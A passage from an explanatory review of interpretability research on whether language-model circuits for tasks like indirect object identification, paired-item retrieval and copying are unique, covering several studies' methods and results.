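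A heuristic beside this circuit shows up when the labels are ordinary words. When sentences about animals were labeled "animal" and sentences about food were labeled "food", Qwen's average margin was 5.40. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels in every example, it fell to 0.35. Following the examples raises the margin in both cases, but choosing the word that fits the sentence raises it in the first and lowers it in the second. Half the sum of the two margins, 2.87, therefore comes from following the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, comes from following the meaning of the words.

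The circuit's 189 heads preserve nearly all of the part that follows the examples, with a loss of 0.16. The part that follows word meaning comes largely from outside the circuit, where some heads normally suppress it. Gao and Gao replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs to isolate the circuit, but this raised the influence of word meaning by 2.8, more than doubling the strength of the heuristic.

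## Does one task have one circuit?

A single task often has more than one circuit. A model may follow several rules, on the same prompt or on different ones, so one circuit that scores well is weak evidence of a single rule. A search may also return several sets of connections that carry out the same rule, so two circuits with little in common are weak evidence of two rules.

### Three ways to find a paired item

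Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models look up items that belong together. A typical prompt lists pairs, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and then asks "What does Tim love?" They found three rules that can act on the same prompt:

- The positional rule uses Tim's place in the list. He is in the fourth pair, so the answer is the item in the fourth pair.
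- The lexical rule finds the pair that contains "Tim" and takes the other item.
- The reflexive rule follows a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already retrieved by way of "Tim".

Some questions need the reflexive rule, though it seems roundabout. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the model's activity at "Tim" can't contain the word "tea", so a search for "tea" won't lead there. The model can instead use "tea" to retrieve a pointer to "Tim", then use the pointer to find the name.

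On an ordinary prompt, all three rules give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the activity at its last token into the first prompt, just before the point where the model retrieves the answer. Each rule now predicts a different item from the first list:

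| Rule | Information copied | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | n/a | tea |

Earlier studies had found that position explained the answers well when the list had two or three groups. With 20 groups, position controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. The positional signal there seems approximately right but too imprecise to pick out one item.

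The lexical and reflexive signals each point to a single item. In groups of three items, the reflexive signal mattered more when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical signal mattered more when the answer came last. This pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

"Pie" was also the answer to the second prompt, so the researchers had to check that they had copied a pointer and not just the answer. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the first. Copying the activity from the same layer did not make the model say "cod", but copying it from the next layer, after retrieval, did. The earlier layer therefore seems to hold a pointer that works only if the item is in the text.

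### How well do the three rules predict the answer?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the rules in a simple formula. For each item in the list:

logit = positional term + lexical bonus + reflexive bonus

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the position the signal indicates, and is wider for positions in the middle of the list. Each bonus goes to only one item. The researchers fitted the formula to the outputs of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in runs with copied activity. The table compares the formula's predictions with the model's outputs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

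| Rules included | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All but lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All but reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (every item equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the main comparison, the average is 0.95 for all three rules and 0.44 for exact position. Blurring the position raises the second average to 0.76, so more than half of the improvement comes from a better description of the positional rule, and the rest comes from adding the other two rules.

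The formula describes how the three signals compete when an intervention makes them point to different answers. It doesn't measure how much each one contributes to an ordinary answer, when they all point to the same one. It also leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when it pointed close to where the positional signal pointed, and weaker when it pointed close to where the reflexive signal pointed.

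The mixture also changes with the length of the text. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical rule lost influence. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often overlook material in the middle of a long text.

The intervention replaces everything at the last token, so it can't show whether the rules act in the same heads. Lee and colleagues' experiment with lettered boxes suggests they can, because individual heads matched items both by order and by identity.

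### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Circuit searches usually average over all prompts and return one circuit. In work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about paired items, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections.

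| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on paired items |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Paired items only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task fails on the other task's prompts, but the circuit found on the mixture does well on both. The mixture circuit shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the paired-items circuit, 28% with both, and 2% with neither. The search had merged two mechanisms, and the high faithfulness score did not reveal this.

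The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants of the same task. A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation would explain. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

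| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Paired items | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In one case, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two did not work for three, perhaps because the larger problem needs everything the smaller one needs and more. The totals mostly describe one task, because questions about paired items supply 101 of the 136 pairs.

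In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between two positions' circuits fell steadily as the positions got farther apart, from 60–76% for neighbouring positions to 41% for the first and eighth.

A changing mixture of the three retrieval rules would not obviously produce this steady fall. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely mainly on position at both ends of a list, so if the mixture were the cause, circuits for the two ends should resemble each other more than they resemble circuits for the middle. If the eighth item was at or near the end of the list, the fall suggests that one rule may use partly different connections for different positions.

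### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every connection on each prompt and records the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then groups prompts with similar sets and finds a circuit for each group.

This worked well when the prompts came from different tasks. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. However, the number of groups is not a count of mechanisms. Three of the seven contained only sequence-completion prompts, although every circuit for one variant of that task transferred to every other variant.

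The results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the method mostly separated the two variants. In four of those seven cases, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

In these within-task tests, the researchers also set the number of groups to the known number of variants. Someone looking for unknown mechanisms wouldn't have that number. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

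### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about non-uniqueness. Their two subgraphs for IOI in GPT-2, which overlap by only 4.1%, came from a search designed to avoid reusing connections. The search gives each connection an adjustable score, which determines whether it is on or off, and trains the scores to minimise:

loss = task error + size penalty + incompleteness penalty + overlap penalty

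The size penalty discourages unnecessary connections. The incompleteness penalty favours a subgraph whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The overlap penalty applies to every connection that an earlier subgraph uses.

The first subgraph has 1,158 connections and the second has 1,289, with 96 in common. Each solves the task by itself. But when the researchers removed the first subgraph and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's connections (93%) remained. This complicates the claim that both are independent mechanisms in normal use.

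If the second subgraph could produce the answer independently, it should have kept working after this removal. Its failure suggests either that both subgraphs depend on some of the 96 shared connections, or that the second works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

Some evidence suggests that the subgraphs depend on shared connections. Over 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the subgraphs used 7,382 different connections and had only 11 in common. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but those 11 connections alone reached over 90% accuracy, so they were enough for most of the task in this test.

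The researchers cut the 11 connections down to three, which still reached 86.7% accuracy. The three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the part of head 10.7 that copies information, then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so the model doesn't depend on any single connection in the chain.

However, removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. One cut already breaks the chain, so the second must disrupt something else that uses these connections. Testing connections one at a time misses such a dependence. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, also found dependencies between pairs of connections that such tests had missed.

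Chen and colleagues give another argument that the chain is dispensable. Removing all three connections from the subgraphs they had found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When they barred the three connections and searched again for the whole task, they found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched separately on each of the two name orders, they found small subgraphs that worked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task is easier when all the prompts have the same order. If the right name always comes first, a subgraph can succeed by copying the first name, regardless of who is giving.

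### Does a subgraph work the same way inside the model?

Head 10.7 is an odd component to find in a minimal circuit for IOI. It is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the name the model is about to predict. It probably appears in the circuit because the ablation changes what the head does.

The three connections bring information only to the part of the head that copies. Nothing about the prompt reaches the head's query or keys, so every position gets the same attention score and the head should spread its attention evenly. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that makes the names it attends to less likely would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. The subgraph would be following the rule "choose the less frequent name", which is not how the head behaves in the intact model.

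An optimised subgraph can reveal a computation that the weights make possible but that the model doesn't normally use. Senthil Kumar warns more generally that zeroing connections pushes later activity outside its usual range, so the result reflects both a connection's importance and the effect of an unfamiliar input. He instead uses resample ablation, which substitutes activity from a matched prompt that has a different answer.

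Chen and colleagues defend zeroing by arguing that activity from another prompt still contains much of the original information, so the subgraph isn't working by itself. Both objections are reasonable, and the choice of method has a large effect. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing the order in which it examined the heads. With activity from another prompt, the resulting circuits all shared 174 of the 608 connections that any of them used, or 29%. With zeroing, the circuits all shared 302 of 6,951, or 4%.

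How much the subgraphs overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra agreement comes from connections that preserve the general output rather than perform the task. The extra agreement could also mean that accuracy in choosing between two names is too loose a requirement to identify the mechanism.

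Their theoretical argument explains why many subgraphs can meet a loose requirement. If each connection adds something to the final logits, a subgraph gives the right answer whenever its contributions add up to a large enough lead for that answer. GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 connections in this analysis, and a huge number of subsets can produce nearly the same sum. Under some assumptions, the proof shows that several such subsets exist with little overlap, but not that the model uses each one as a separate mechanism.

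### Different circuits for one mechanism

Repeated searches can find different circuits even when nothing suggests that the model computes differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to supply the target.

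The researchers made four sets of prompts, each with words from one frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth set with words from all four bands. They ran ACDC three times for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using fresh prompts for each run, which gave 75 circuits.

Across the five models, circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band overlapped by 38%, while circuits for different bands overlapped by 37% on average. Most of the difference between circuits therefore appeared without any change in how common the words were.

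To see whether this small difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections found for all five sets of prompts. They added the connections found for only one set and measured how much accuracy rose on each set. The average gain on the other sets was 81–97% of the gain on the set the connections came from. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most sets were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

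A circuit's remaining advantage on its own set was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers used average activity for the ablation. They also swapped internal activity between prompts from different bands and found it interchangeable. They conclude that the search samples from many equivalent subgraphs, and call the misleading differences "phantom specialization".

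A negative result like this is useful only if the tests could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was induction, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both connections and function.

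How researchers run a circuit also affects whether they can see such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raises measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Almost any circuit may then appear to work on every kind of prompt.

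The copying task gives heuristics little to use because its random words contain no titles, names or grammar. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. But both studies describe circuits as connections between whole components. Two rules that share a head, such as "any name" and "aunt's name" in the Aunt Sally example, could use the same connections, and in that case these tests would not tell them apart.

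### What separately trained models share

Researchers can also compare models with different connections by what the models represent. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* looks for a small set of directions along which a model's activity varies across prompts and which affect the answer. The method tests these directions by keeping only them, and then by removing only them.

In one experiment, three small transformers learned to predict a random sequence with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each model had a three-dimensional core, within its 64 dimensions of activity, that was necessary and sufficient for the task. Although the cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, their contents matched almost perfectly after a change of coordinates.

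In six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction controlled subject–verb agreement. Reversing it made the models prefer plural verbs after singular subjects and vice versa. The correlation between models from different families ranged from 0.62 to 0.94.

IOI needed more dimensions. A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token could produce the right name or reverse the choice, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. The behaviour fell close to chance only when larger cores, totalling 16 to 143 dimensions, were removed at both the repeated name and the last token.

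A linear map described how the first core affected the second. When the study altered the first core in one model, that model's own map predicted 77% of the change in its second core. A map from another model, after alignment, predicted 60%.

These results are good evidence that separately trained models represent some of the same information in related ways, but they don't show how many rules produce that information. In GPT-2 small, for example, a position signal and a name signal both help steer the name movers away from "John". A core that represents the result could look the same whether one signal or both contributed.

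### Can the evidence ever single out one explanation?

Even a complete search may leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that, when altered, behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

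As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from such small networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear.

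Some of this ambiguity comes from equivalent procedures rather than from heuristics. A model can compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. These two procedures give the same answer on every input, so no choice of inputs can tell them apart. A heuristic and the general rule disagree on some inputs, so researchers can often distinguish them even when they can't determine exactly which connections carry out each one.

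Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. Uniqueness matters more for a claim that a particular component performs a step, because another valid explanation may place that step elsewhere.

### Testing for separate rules

To tell non-unique subgraphs from separate rules, researchers first repeat the search on similar prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, to measure how much circuits differ by chance. They can then test circuits found on one kind of prompt on another kind. They also need to compare what the circuits do on prompts where the possible rules give different answers.

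| What the model has | Circuits exchanged between kinds of prompt | Rules made to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, several possible subgraphs | Work both ways | All the subgraphs give the same answer |
| Different rules for different prompts | Fail in at least one direction | Each circuit follows its own rule |
| Several rules on every prompt | Can work both ways | The answer depends on which signal changes |

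Swapping circuits between kinds of prompt can't show that several rules act on every prompt, because each circuit may contain all of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could separate the three retrieval rules only by making them point to different items. A swap that fails in only one direction is also ambiguous, because one kind of prompt may need more of the same mechanism.

Researchers could test whether the three-connection IOI subgraph favours the less frequent name by using prompts that mention "Mary" three times and "John" twice. If it does, it should output "John". The intact GPT-2 small still favoured the right name on average in Nainani and colleagues' tests with three mentions, so the subgraph and the full model would be following different rules.

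The same prompts could show whether Chen and colleagues' two large subgraphs follow the same rule or different ones. Showing that GPT-2 normally uses both subgraphs would require another experiment, in which researchers leave the whole model running, alter the information that only one subgraph carries, and check whether the answer changes.
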